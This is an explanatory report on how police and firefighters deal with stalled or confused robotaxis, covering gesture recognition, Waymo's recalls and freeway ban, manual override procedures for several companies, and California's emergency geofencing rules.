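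Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, the cause was more likely a break in communication with Baidu's central system than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggest that either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms triggered a "safe stop" in each car, and that the designers may not have considered how traffic would be affected if much of the fleet stopped at once. These were early opinions, and the official investigation was still open.

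Waymo's cars in San Francisco stood waiting for answers that came too slowly, whereas Baidu's cars in Wuhan appear to have stopped because they lost contact, if Zhu is right. Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should have pulled over, as several American companies often design theirs to do. That requires an ADS that can find a safe place and drive there without outside help, and the company has to test it with many cars trying to pull over along the same roadside.

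The Chinese government reacted more strongly than California did. It suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The pause also kept Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide from expanding, although the cars that stopped in Wuhan were Baidu's.

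## Can the car follow an officer's signals by itself?

A car that obeyed an officer's signals directly would not need an available remote assistant or a working connection. It could have left a dark San Francisco junction as soon as somebody waved it through. Waymo's cars can already do part of this. In May 2026, at least one stopped for an officer's hand signal, but moments later it set off again without permission and crashed.

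### From a raised palm to a stopped car

The software has to get through six steps between the camera image and the brakes:

1. **Detect the person.** A neural network picks out people in the camera images, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, places each of them on the street.
2. **Recognise the role.** Clothing gives some evidence, such as a uniform or a reflective vest. Position gives more, because a person standing in the middle of a junction and facing the traffic is probably directing it.
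3. **Track the pose.** Another network marks the shoulders, elbows, wrists and other joints in each frame, then links them over time into a moving stick figure called a skeleton.
4. **Classify the gesture.** A model takes the last second or so of movement and gives a probability to each gesture on its list, such as "stop" or "go".
5. **Work out who the gesture is for.** The software compares the direction of the officer's face, chest and arm with the positions of the cars nearby.
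6. **Apply the order.** The planning software has to rank the order above the traffic light or the one-way sign, and still find a safe path.

If each of the six steps works 98 percent of the time and the failures are unrelated, all six work only about 89 percent of the time (0.98⁶). A developer can instead train one "end-to-end" network to go straight from sensor data to a driving path. That network learns the steps from examples, so it is harder to find out which one failed.

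A signal that any driver would understand can be ambiguous to a classifier, which has to assign every movement to one of a fixed set of categories. A raised palm can be an order to stop, a greeting or a thank-you. An officer who holds back the cars on her left while beckoning those on her right gives two orders at once. A driver can make eye contact with her, remember which lane moved last and see the smoke behind her, but a skeleton of her pose includes none of that information. In the burning street, "back up and take that alley" may not be one of the categories. The classifier might then label the signal "stop", because a pushing palm looks much like a raised one.

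People who direct traffic are also rare. Suppose a car passes 10,000 other people for each one who is directing traffic, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for an officer. It will then make ten such mistakes for every real officer it passes. A mistake does little harm if the car only slows down, but a lot if the car drives through a red light because the person waved.

### Sirens, lights, cones and tape

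Responders also direct traffic with sounds, lights and objects. Microphones on the car can pick up a siren's changing pitch, and the software can estimate the siren's direction from differences in when the sound reaches each microphone. With two microphones 1.5 metres apart, the difference is at most 4.4 milliseconds. Echoes off buildings can make the siren seem to come from the wrong street.

The software needs several frames of video to detect flashing lights, and what the lights mean depends on where they are. A driver should pull over for lights coming up behind, slowly pass lights on the shoulder, and stay back from lights weaving across a freeway.

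A flare is a small bright point on the road, and its own smoke can hide it. Cones are easy to detect individually, but the software may not recognize, as a driver would, that a row of them closes a lane even when each gap is wide enough for a car. Police tape is thin, sags and moves in the wind, so lidar gets few reflections from it. The software also has to recognize that the tape means the way is closed, even though a car could drive through it.

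### What researchers have tested

Gesture research has had little data to work with. To help fill a gap in existing driving data sets, *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2020) presents 250 sequences of several actors making traffic control gestures. Each sequence lasts 16 to 90 seconds, so the whole set is roughly one to six hours long.

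Each sequence is a 3D skeleton, and the model has to classify the gesture at every moment instead of once at the end. This is close to what a car has to do, because it can't wait for an officer to finish signaling. Wiederer and colleagues compared eight neural networks on the data. Some carry information forward from one frame to the next, and others treat the body as a set of connected joints.

The Chinese data set TPGR has 21 videos of people imitating eight typical gestures of Chinese traffic police. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene data, calls it the only publicly available set of police gestures, although Wiederer and colleagues had released another five years earlier. The survey also criticises TPGR because some videos were recorded indoors or on sidewalks, where no officer directs traffic, and because the labels start late. The delay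 is meant to give a model more time to gather evidence, but it can teach the model to respond late.

*Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) uses real street video, but of pedestrians rather than officers. It classifies their gestures into four groups: stop, go, thanks or greeting, and no gesture. The software finds people's joints in ordinary 2D video and calculates 76 features of pose and movement from them. The position and speed of the hands were especially useful for telling the groups apart, which makes sense because a greeting and an order to stop can look identical in a still picture. The classifier was right 87 percent of the time.

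That is a decent result for real video, but no car should drive through a red light because of a system this inaccurate. Thirteen answers in 100 were wrong, and a single accuracy figure gives a harmless mistake, such as missing a greeting, the same weight as reading "stop" as "go", which could kill somebody.

A gesture score also leaves out most of the six steps. It doesn't measure whether the software can distinguish an officer from a pedestrian or detect that an order is meant for its car. Actors tend to make one clear gesture at a time, while a real officer may flick two fingers or wave a flashlight in the rain. Officers in Austin may not use the eight Chinese gestures. A more useful test would measure how often a car did what a real officer wanted, how long it took, and how often it responded to someone who hadn't given an order.

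### An order the car did not keep

Waymo's general claims are hard to compare with such a test. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson described two recalls in November 2026 as "standard steps" to improve how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions with manual traffic control, but gave no error rate.

The recall on manual traffic control provides a more specific example of what a car can do. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that an officer signalled the car to stop and it stopped at the line. If that is right, the car completed all six steps.

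Cross traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same collision. One morning in May, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, then moved off after the cross traffic cleared. An officer had directed another car into the junction, and the two collided, with the Waymo car doing 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars were towed. The report doesn't mention an officer telling the Waymo car to stop, so if this is the same crash, anyone reading only that report would think the car had misjudged a gap, not that it had failed to follow an officer's order to stop.

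The car wrongly treated an officer it couldn't see as one who had left. A human driver assumes that an order to stop holds until the officer cancels it. Software that plans only from what the sensors currently detect will drop the order as soon as something blocks their view of the officer, so the developer has to make it store the order.

The software also needs a rule for when a stored order ends, because an officer may walk away without waving anyone on. A sensible one would keep the car stopped while the officer is out of sight and alert a remote assistant if the officer doesn't reappear within a few seconds.

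AutoSpies reports that Waymo began installing an update in mid-September, four months after the crash. Waymo finished on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

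The update addresses one way the car can misread an officer. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks about other situations, such as someone posing as an officer who waves the car through a red light, or a police detour onto a highway the car isn't allowed to use. The detour raises the same problem as an alley outside the car's operational design domain.

### "Backsliding" on city streets

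In spring 2026, emergency officials from Austin and San Francisco met privately with NHTSA to discuss how the cars behaved. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of San Francisco's emergency department, told the meeting that the city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which quotes the remark from a Wired report, adds that a responder whose hand signals don't work has to talk into the car or phone the company and hope for a quick answer.

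Waymo told Wired that it had contacted San Francisco officials to set up clearer lines of communication. That may help with slow phone calls, but it doesn't address the complaint that the cars themselves had got worse.

Carroll gave no figures, so the remark could mean that responders are meeting more confused cars because the fleet has grown, even if each car behaves as well as before. It could also mean that the software has become worse at some things while improving at others, as happened with school buses after an earlier software change. Waymo could settle the question by replaying the same recorded police scenes through each software release and publishing the results.

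### Closed lanes and a traffic break

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Miami. In six cases on April 11 and 19, 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn about closures and respond to them, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

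On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said the ADS had either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Better cone detection can solve only the second problem, because a car that detects every cone may still drive between two of them if the software scores another hazard as worse.

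Elliot Slade and his fiancée were probably in one of the seven cars. He described the ride in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. Near a merge, the car sped up to highway speed along a construction lane for about 20 seconds while police chased it. It then left the freeway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood, where a Waymo representative finally spoke to them.

SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that another of Slade's videos shows a remote operator taking over before this happened. Waymo's assistants normally advise the car rather than steer it, so the video may show only that one had started to help. Either way, the help did not keep the car out of the lane.

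Waymo paused its freeway rides that week. It filed a recall of 3,871 cars with NHTSA on June 17. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. It also changed how a car in such a zone responds to emergency vehicles. Separately, Waymo let remote assistants do more once a car had entered a construction zone.

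According to the filing, the return to freeways began on June 25, but the press reported it in July. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) appeared on July 29. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* describes a gradual return, which would explain the gap.

The problem continued after the recall. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers. On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

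A day later, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind highway patrol cars running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on, so nobody can pass. This clears the road ahead for a crew to remove debris or deal with a crash.

The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins said the car had also failed to detect some of the officer's hand motions.

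A human driver wouldn't have needed the hand motions. Hogan recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first came across one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road, but many times "it can’t understand context".

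Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9. Clubic notes that three days earlier, to reduce the risk, Waymo had adjusted where its cars could drive.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department stressed that the November incidents happened after Waymo had already taken corrective action for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

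Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company's November 19 recall over closed freeway lanes still had no software fix on November 30, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until there is one.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the closed-lane cases caused no collisions or injuries. In May it had said its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, 11 incidents in 40 days would be about one per 36,000 passages. But all 11 happened on freeways, and the 10,000 figure includes other roads, so the freeway rate could be much higher. It is also hard to call the incidents isolated when all 11 were of the same kind and followed a recall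 meant to prevent them.

Koopman has suggested that Waymo's move to end-to-end AI is a deeper cause. He told The Verge, according to Clubic, that Waymo had had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the change. A system that learns from examples can fail when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. His explanation fits the incidents, but outsiders can't confirm it because Waymo's June filing doesn't discuss how the software learns.

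### Should the car obey or ask first?

The answer depends on what the gesture tells the car to do. Obeying a mistaken "stop" usually costs a few seconds on a city street, so the car should stop even if the software is only half sure. It can send a prompt while it waits. A mistaken "go" can put the car in front of cross traffic. Assuming a remote assistant would give the right answer, the car should go without asking only if:

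(1 − p) × harm of going wrongly < harm of waiting for an answer

Here p is the probability that the officer really means this car to go. If going wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the car should go only when p is above 99.9 percent. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, waiting does more harm, so the ratio might fall to 50 and the threshold to 98 percent. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why one fixed level of confidence won't suit every scene.

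Asking an assistant can also fail, because the assistant may be wrong, as in the Austin school bus case, or too busy to answer, as in the San Francisco power cut. Police are likely to direct traffic by hand during a power cut, so a car that can reliably obey them would be most useful when assistants are busiest.

A car could also check its understanding with the officer, as drivers often do, by creeping forward at walking pace and stopping if the officer raises a palm. This takes a few seconds and needs no connection. But it would only be safe where the first few metres are clear, and an officer busy with a hose or a casualty may not be watching.

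At 70 mph, a car travels more than 150 metres in five seconds, so on a freeway it may be past the cones before a remote assistant has looked at the video. The car needs a cautious default that it can apply alone. For a traffic break, this default could be a written rule never to overtake a police car that is moving across the lanes with its lights on. The software wouldn't have to interpret gestures, but it would have to distinguish this police car from one parked on the shoulder, which drivers are supposed to pass.

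In the burning street, the car should stop immediately when the officer raises a palm, then request guidance about the alley. If the guidance is slow or wrong, the officer will have to walk over and move the car.

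## How can a responder at the scene take control of the car?

In a manual override, a person at the vehicle disengages the automated driving system (ADS) and drives the car manually. A Waymo car has a steering wheel, but its gear selector, parking brake and start button don't respond until a Waymo employee authorises manual mode. Each company explains its own procedure in a guide for first responders, such as Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its Jaguar cars.

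The officer has to find out whether the automated driving system (ADS) is on, keep the car still, reach somebody at the company, open a door, get the ADS disengaged and drive away. Any of these steps can hold up the rest.

### Is the ADS on?

A stopped robotaxi can look the same whether it is stuck or about to pull away, so a firefighter needs to know whether its automated driving system (ADS) is engaged before walking in front of it. Waymo's guide, Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) and Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) describe different signs for telling whether the ADS is engaged.

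| Car | ADS on | ADS off |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar | The gear selector doesn't respond | The gears change, or the start button works |
| Tesla Model Y | "SELF-DRIVING" in blue on the front touchscreen | Hazard lights flash at about twice the normal rate |
| Zoox | Green indicator lights on the body | The indicators are orange, purple or unlit |

All of these signs have weaknesses. The Waymo test works only from inside the car, and Waymo's hazard lights don't help because they come on whenever the car has pulled over or stopped for a long time. Tesla tells responders to assume the ADS is on unless the hazard lights are flashing rapidly. But the lights also flash rapidly when a car with a lost connection or faulty hardware is looking for somewhere to pull over, so a car with rapidly flashing lights may still be driving itself. Zoox's green indicators mean that the ADS is engaged, but somebody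 used to traffic lights could take them as permission to approach.

On October 23, 2026, NHTSA announced a proposed standard for ADS marker lamps, which would glow cyan, a greenish blue, while an ADS is driving. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, at least one lamp would have to be visible from the front, the rear and each side. The lamps would sit at least 15 inches above the ground and be no brighter than the parking lights. Mercedes-Benz already had approval in 2023 to use similar lights on cars with its Level 3 system.

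The lamps would be optional, which makes them much less useful to a responder. A lit lamp would show that the ADS is on, but a car without a lit lamp might have a human driver, a disengaged ADS or no marker lamps at all. NHTSA could fix this by requiring the lamps on every driverless car. Even then, a lamp would not show whether the car was about to move.

NHTSA took comments until November 26. One commenter, Maxim Vovenko, warned that drivers who recognise a driverless car may cut in front of it because they expect it to brake, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. That could happen, but anyone can already recognise a Waymo car by the sensors on its roof. The objection applies more to a Tesla Model Y, which looks much like a private car.

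### Keeping the car still

A Waymo car will not drive itself if it is in Park, the parking brake is on, an airbag has gone off or any door is open. A responder can't select Park or apply the parking brake while the automated driving system (ADS) is on, so the practical way to keep the car from driving itself is to open a door and leave it open. Waymo's staff can unlock the doors remotely. If there is no time for that, the responder can break a window.

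An open door also stops Tesla's cars, as does a passenger unbuckling a seat belt. Tesla recommends blocking the door so it can't close, and waiting for a company representative to confirm that the ADS is off. Both companies tell responders to put chocks under the wheels, because a car can roll even when nothing is driving it.

An open door makes the car safer to approach, but the ADS can't drive away to clear the street until somebody shuts it. A responder therefore needs to decide early whether to hold the car where it is or have the company move it.

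If Tesla's robotaxi support line doesn't answer, the company recommends "caging" the car before touching it, which means placing obstacles in front, behind and to the sides, where the cameras can see them. Caging needs no connection, but it depends on the car recognising the obstacles. NHTSA has complained that driverless cars fail to recognise objects such as cones, so it would be unwise to rely on caging alone for protection.

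### Reaching somebody at the company

Waymo has a 24-hour hotline for responders. Callers give their name and agency, the car's number and licence plate, and its location. Responders can also scan a QR code beside either side mirror to start the call from their own phone, or press a disengage button on the steering wheel to have Waymo's staff call the car. The button is probably better for someone already inside, because they don't have to identify the car.

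A responder outside the car can talk to Tesla's staff through speakers in the Cybercab's door pillars, or to a Zoox remote operator through an audio system in the vehicle's doors. Zoox's operators can also play recorded warnings, including one that the vehicle is about to move.

Since July 2026, California has required companies to provide a two-way voice link and answer responders within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists access to a manual override, updated training and yearly revisions of each company's responder plan. The 30-second limit addresses failures such as the 53-minute hold during San Francisco's power cut, but it sets no deadline for moving the car. A company could answer within ten seconds and then take five minutes to verify the caller and release the controls.

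If the car has crashed, getting in can be the slowest part. The button that opens a Zoox door glows green when it works and red when it doesn't. The powered doors work for only about five minutes after a crash, until the batteries drain. After that, a responder has to break the glass, pull a handle inside and drag the door open.

### Driving, towing or pushing

Once Waymo's staff have checked who the responder is, they authorise manual mode. The responder confirms the change by trying the gears and then drives the car like any other. In 2019, responders could put Waymo's Chrysler minivans into manual mode with a combination of buttons, according to 9to5Google (2019), but in the Jaguar the buttons start a phone call.

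Requiring Waymo's approval makes it hard for a thief to drive off in an empty car, but the override then needs a working connection and a free employee. A stuck car needs the same things to get remote assistance, so both remedies can fail at once. Motional's staff should normally move its Ioniq 5, but if they are unavailable in an emergency, a responder can drive it with the console's drive mode set to "M".

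Motional's arrangement works better during a network failure. As a compromise, a company worried about theft could have the car release its controls automatically when a responder's call goes unanswered for a minute, but limit it to walking pace. That limit would keep a thief from getting far while still letting a firefighter move the car the short distance that is usually needed.

Tesla says a responder dealing with its Model Y robotaxi should first ask the company to move the car remotely. If that fails, the responder can show a badge to a camera on the car and then request access to the controls. Towing is the last option. Trying the remote move first saves the responder some work if it succeeds, but a failed attempt delays the other options.

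Responders can also cut a car's power. In Waymo's Jaguar, they do this by cutting two cables under the hood and removing a section of each. The car can then no longer drive itself, but it also can't shift out of Park, so it may be stuck in the street.

Waymo recommends moving a disabled car on a flatbed truck because towing it on its wheels can cause serious damage. In an emergency, such as when nobody at the company answers, it accepts that responders will clear the road by whatever means are appropriate and will probably damage some sensors. This exception, which could matter to a fire crew with a blocked ambulance behind it, is in a note at the bottom of the towing page.

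### Ninety seconds in Austin

Early on March 1, 2026, a Waymo car was picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. Axios reconstructed what happened next from a bystander's nearly two-minute video.

For about the first 30 seconds, people shouted at the car, and one man suggested getting into it, though he couldn't have driven it without Waymo's authorisation. Then a police officer arrived and scanned the QR code with his phone. He was in the front seat about 30 seconds later, and took nearly another minute to disengage the automated driving system with Waymo's help and drive the car into a parking garage.

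The officer's part therefore took about a minute and a half. Waymo says the whole episode, including the time before he reached the car, took under three minutes. This was close to the best case for a manual override, because an officer who knew about the QR code was nearby, his phone worked, somebody answered and the car was undamaged.

The override cleared the street, but too late for the ambulance, whose driver backed out and took another route, according to Futurism.

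Police said the blockage had no serious consequences, and a spokesperson for the county's ambulance service told Axios that its crews had training in handling stopped or unresponsive driverless cars. But Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called the blocking of an ambulance during such an event "an unacceptable operational failure". These judgements are compatible, because the ambulance had another way through but might have had to wait if it had been on a one-lane street with vehicles behind it.

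The timing also shows that California's 30-second rule can achieve little by itself. The officer got in about 30 seconds after scanning the code, so Waymo presumably answered within that limit, although the rule doesn't apply in Texas. Most of his time at the car came after the answer. A limit on the time from the first call to a clear lane would be closer to what an ambulance crew needs, but some of that time depends on the responder rather than the company.

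### Who should have to move the car?

San Francisco held its hearing on the December power cut the day after the shooting. Mary Ellen Carroll complained there that police and firefighters increasingly had to act as "default roadside assistance" and move the cars themselves. She did not think this was tenable.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked what Waymo was doing to free responders for other work. Waymo's Sam Cooper cited online training that had reached 1,000 of the city's responders. Mahmood replied that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do roadside assistance and would only train them to do it better. He had a point, since responders still have to do each job when training makes it shorter.

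Waymo told SFGate that responders had asked for the ability to disengage the ADS and move its cars. The company said it does not want responders moving cars to become the default, and it tries to limit this by having the cars leave the traffic lane on their own. This answers only part of Carroll's complaint, because a fire department can want the ability to move a car in an emergency and still object to using it regularly.

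Waymo's own staff have sometimes asked responders to move a car. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* describes a 911 recording from California that TechCrunch obtained through a public records request. A remote assistance worker explains that the highway patrol has turned everyone around but that "our car is not able to turn around", and wants officers at the scene to drive it away. One recording doesn't show that such requests are routine, but it casts doubt on the idea that the override exists only because responders wanted it.

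Waymo could establish how often responders drive its Jaguars. Its staff have to authorise manual mode each time, so the company should have a complete record. That record would not include cars that a crew pushed or towed without calling. If Waymo published the number by city and month, along with how long each responder spent at the car, readers could see whether the practice is becoming less common as the fleet grows.

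Much of the training also takes up public employees' working hours. Waymo reports that it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at more than 150 agencies. If each session took an hour, that would be about 17 years of full-time work for one person. The company provides the instructors and a free online course, which Smart Cities Dive describes as three modules on how the cars behave, how to approach them, and how to free passengers or disconnect the battery. Agencies have to release staff for the training, and some also write their own material. The Culver City Police Department (2024) issued officers a bulletin that repeats Waymo's steps for disabling the ADS.

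Responders have more procedures to learn as more companies put driverless vehicles on the road. Texas requires commercial operators to file a plan for dealing with first responders, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). By February 2026, Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies, some of them truck developers. An officer in any one city will meet only some of these vehicles, but even two or three procedures are easy to confuse under stress, and firefighters can't be expected to remember which company uses a green light to signal danger.

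Responders bear the physical risk too. The officer in Austin sat in an unfamiliar car near a shooting and waited for somebody on the phone to let him drive it. A Waymo roadside worker could move the car without taking a responder away from an emergency, but would usually arrive much later. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's crews also got stuck in traffic.

It makes sense for a responder to move a car that is blocking an ambulance, because nobody else can do it soon enough. If the car is only holding up traffic, the company should send its own staff, and it should keep enough of them nearby to do this. Companies would have a reason to do so if they were charged for responders' time, though San Francisco would probably need the state's help to charge them because it can't regulate robotaxis itself.

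### When there is no steering wheel

Zoox's vehicle has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. On July 30, 2026, federal regulators cleared the company to charge for rides in it, subject to state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected that Zoox had promised safe operation without supporting data. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that an automated vehicle doesn't really need a steering wheel, which is true while the automated driving system is working.

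Under Zoox's September 2025 plan, responders cannot disengage the automated driving system (ADS) or drive the vehicle. Only a Zoox remote operator or a Zoox support worker at the scene can disengage the ADS. If the vehicle can't move under its own power, a crew has to tow it. The vehicle weighs 2,650 kilograms, and not even Zoox's support workers can release the parking brake by hand, so the crew has to chock two wheels, attach straps, slide a skate (a small wheeled platform) under each tyre and winch the vehicle onto a flatbed.

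Towing a Zoox vehicle takes time. If no Zoox worker is available, responders may instead move it aside with a push bumper, the reinforced bar on the front of many police cars, but this could damage its sensors. Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained* reports that 20 Las Vegas responders were told at a training session that pulling the vehicle works better than pushing it. When they asked whether they could shut it off themselves, they were told that Zoox was working on a way to do that.

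Responders can drive Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying riders in parts of Austin in September 2026, using a box on its touchscreen that works as a joystick. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* explains that swiping up or down should move the car forwards or backwards, and swiping sideways should turn it. There are also buttons to stop the car and sound the horn.

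A responder can use the joystick only after Tesla unlocks it. According to the company's instructions, quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, a representative checks the responder's identity first. Two riders tried the joystick and could not move their cars, which is some evidence that the lock works. Nobody has published a test of whether a responder can quickly steer a car out of an alley with one finger.

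Jalopnik quotes a warning that the touchscreen "could fail a firefighter in an emergency situation in numerous ways". The firefighter might be wearing gloves or have wet or dirty hands, and the crash that disabled the car might also have broken the screen.

If the joystick doesn't work, responders can try pushing the car. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) allows this only for a very short distance and only when there is little risk of fire or electric shock. The car must be in Neutral and have low-voltage power, which runs the touchscreen, door locks and lights. The parking brake comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 mph or the power runs low. After the airbags have gone off, responders can push the car only if it can still shift into Neutral.

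The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so somebody has to turn the front tyres by hand. Tesla lists this as a step in loading the car onto a tow truck, and Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* interprets it as applying to pushing too. A firefighter would then have to get down beside the wheel just before others push the car.

Almost every way of moving a Cybercab needs its low-voltage electrical system. If that power fails, the screen goes dark and the doors become heavy. Cutting the power on purpose also disables the outside microphones and speakers, so the responder has to switch to a phone to keep talking to Tesla. An external supply can restore enough power to open the hood, but it must provide 48 volts, so the 12-volt packs that start ordinary cars won't work. Tesla advises against reconnecting power after a crash because it could start a fire.

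Texas firefighters have asked federal regulators to require a steering wheel in self-driving cars, according to *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026). Jalopnik reports that the Cybercab is also under federal safety investigation over its lack of ordinary controls. A wheel would be easier to use than a joystick on a screen, especially in gloves. Waymo's newer van, the Ojai, still has a steering wheel (heise online, *Waymo Ojai*).

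But a steering wheel would help less than the firefighters might hope. The officer in Austin had one and still had to wait for Waymo. Some of Tesla's test Cybercabs also have a wheel, but it is steer-by-wire, which means it controls the front wheels through an electrical signal and doesn't work without power. Responders would gain more from a requirement that they can release the brakes and steer without power or the company's permission, with a speed limit or a special key to deter thieves.

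California's rule on access to a manual override could lead to something similar, but the DMV didn't explain in its announcement what the rule means for a vehicle without driving controls. Tesla's joystick might satisfy it. Zoox's September 2025 plan, written before the state adopted the rule, allows only Zoox staff to disengage the automated driving system. Zoox will have to give responders their own control unless the state counts a phone call to the company as an override.

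## How can officials clear cars from an area, and how are their orders verified?

Officials can clear driverless cars from an area through emergency geofencing. An official names the area, and the company must tell its whole fleet to leave or avoid it. This helps when an officer has moved one robotaxi away from a fire by hand but others may still arrive. Geofencing became a legal duty in California on July 1, 2026, under a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, and regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026.

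### What a message must contain

Under the enacted law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), officials can use an emergency geofencing message to order driverless cars to "leave or avoid an area because of an emergency". They can send it by any commonly available means of communication and identify the area by street address, intersection, coordinates or another customary description. The law defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to prevent or limit harm to life, health, property or essential public services. The message must also give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official can extend it.

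Police officers, firefighters, ambulance workers and dispatchers can send a message, and the legal definition of "emergency response official" "is not limited to" them. The law sets no minimum rank, so a patrol officer could apparently close a street to driverless cars without asking a supervisor. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft listed events that could justify a message, such as a collision or an obstacle on the road. The enacted version leaves more to the official's judgement.

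California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an "avoidance area" as "a defined location identified by emergency response officials through an emergency geofencing message". The company "must issue direction to its fleet of autonomous vehicles to leave or avoid" the area for as long as the official specifies. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which governs commercial service, gives the company two minutes from receiving the message to issue that direction.

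The two-minute limit therefore applies to the company's instruction, and the presence of robotaxis in the area after two minutes does not by itself break the rule. The California DMV described a stricter duty when it announced the regulations, writing that any car already inside the zone "must exit" and no others may enter. An earlier draft, California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025), prohibited driverless operation in the area until the agency authorised it again. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that commenters objected that the draft went beyond the 2024 law, and the department agreed and changed it.

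The law's geofencing duty applies to driverless trucks as well as robotaxis, but the paragraph in which the DMV asks companies to certify that they will meet the two-minute limit covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds.

### From the fire to the car

Before an agency can send its first message, it must notify each company that it wants to use geofencing. The company then has 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide everything the agency needs to send messages. The law sets no common format or shared address, so a city with three robotaxi companies may have to learn three procedures.

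Suppose the incident commander, the person in charge at the fire, wants the surrounding block clear for 90 minutes. The times in this table are illustrative, except for the two-minute limit.

| Step | Time | Does the two-minute limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The commander chooses the area and radios a dispatcher | 1 minute | No |
| The dispatcher sends the message to the company | 1 minute | No |
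| The company checks the message, marks the area on its map and instructs its fleet | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Each car receives the instruction and plans a new route | 10 seconds | No |
| A car in the area drives out | 1 minute on an open street, much longer in a jam | No |

On these figures, the street is clear just over five minutes after the commander's decision. More cars can arrive in the meantime. At 20 mph, a car covers two-thirds of a mile in two minutes, so one that was several blocks away when the company received the message could reach the fire before getting the instruction. The commander can allow for this by naming a larger area, but that diverts more cars.

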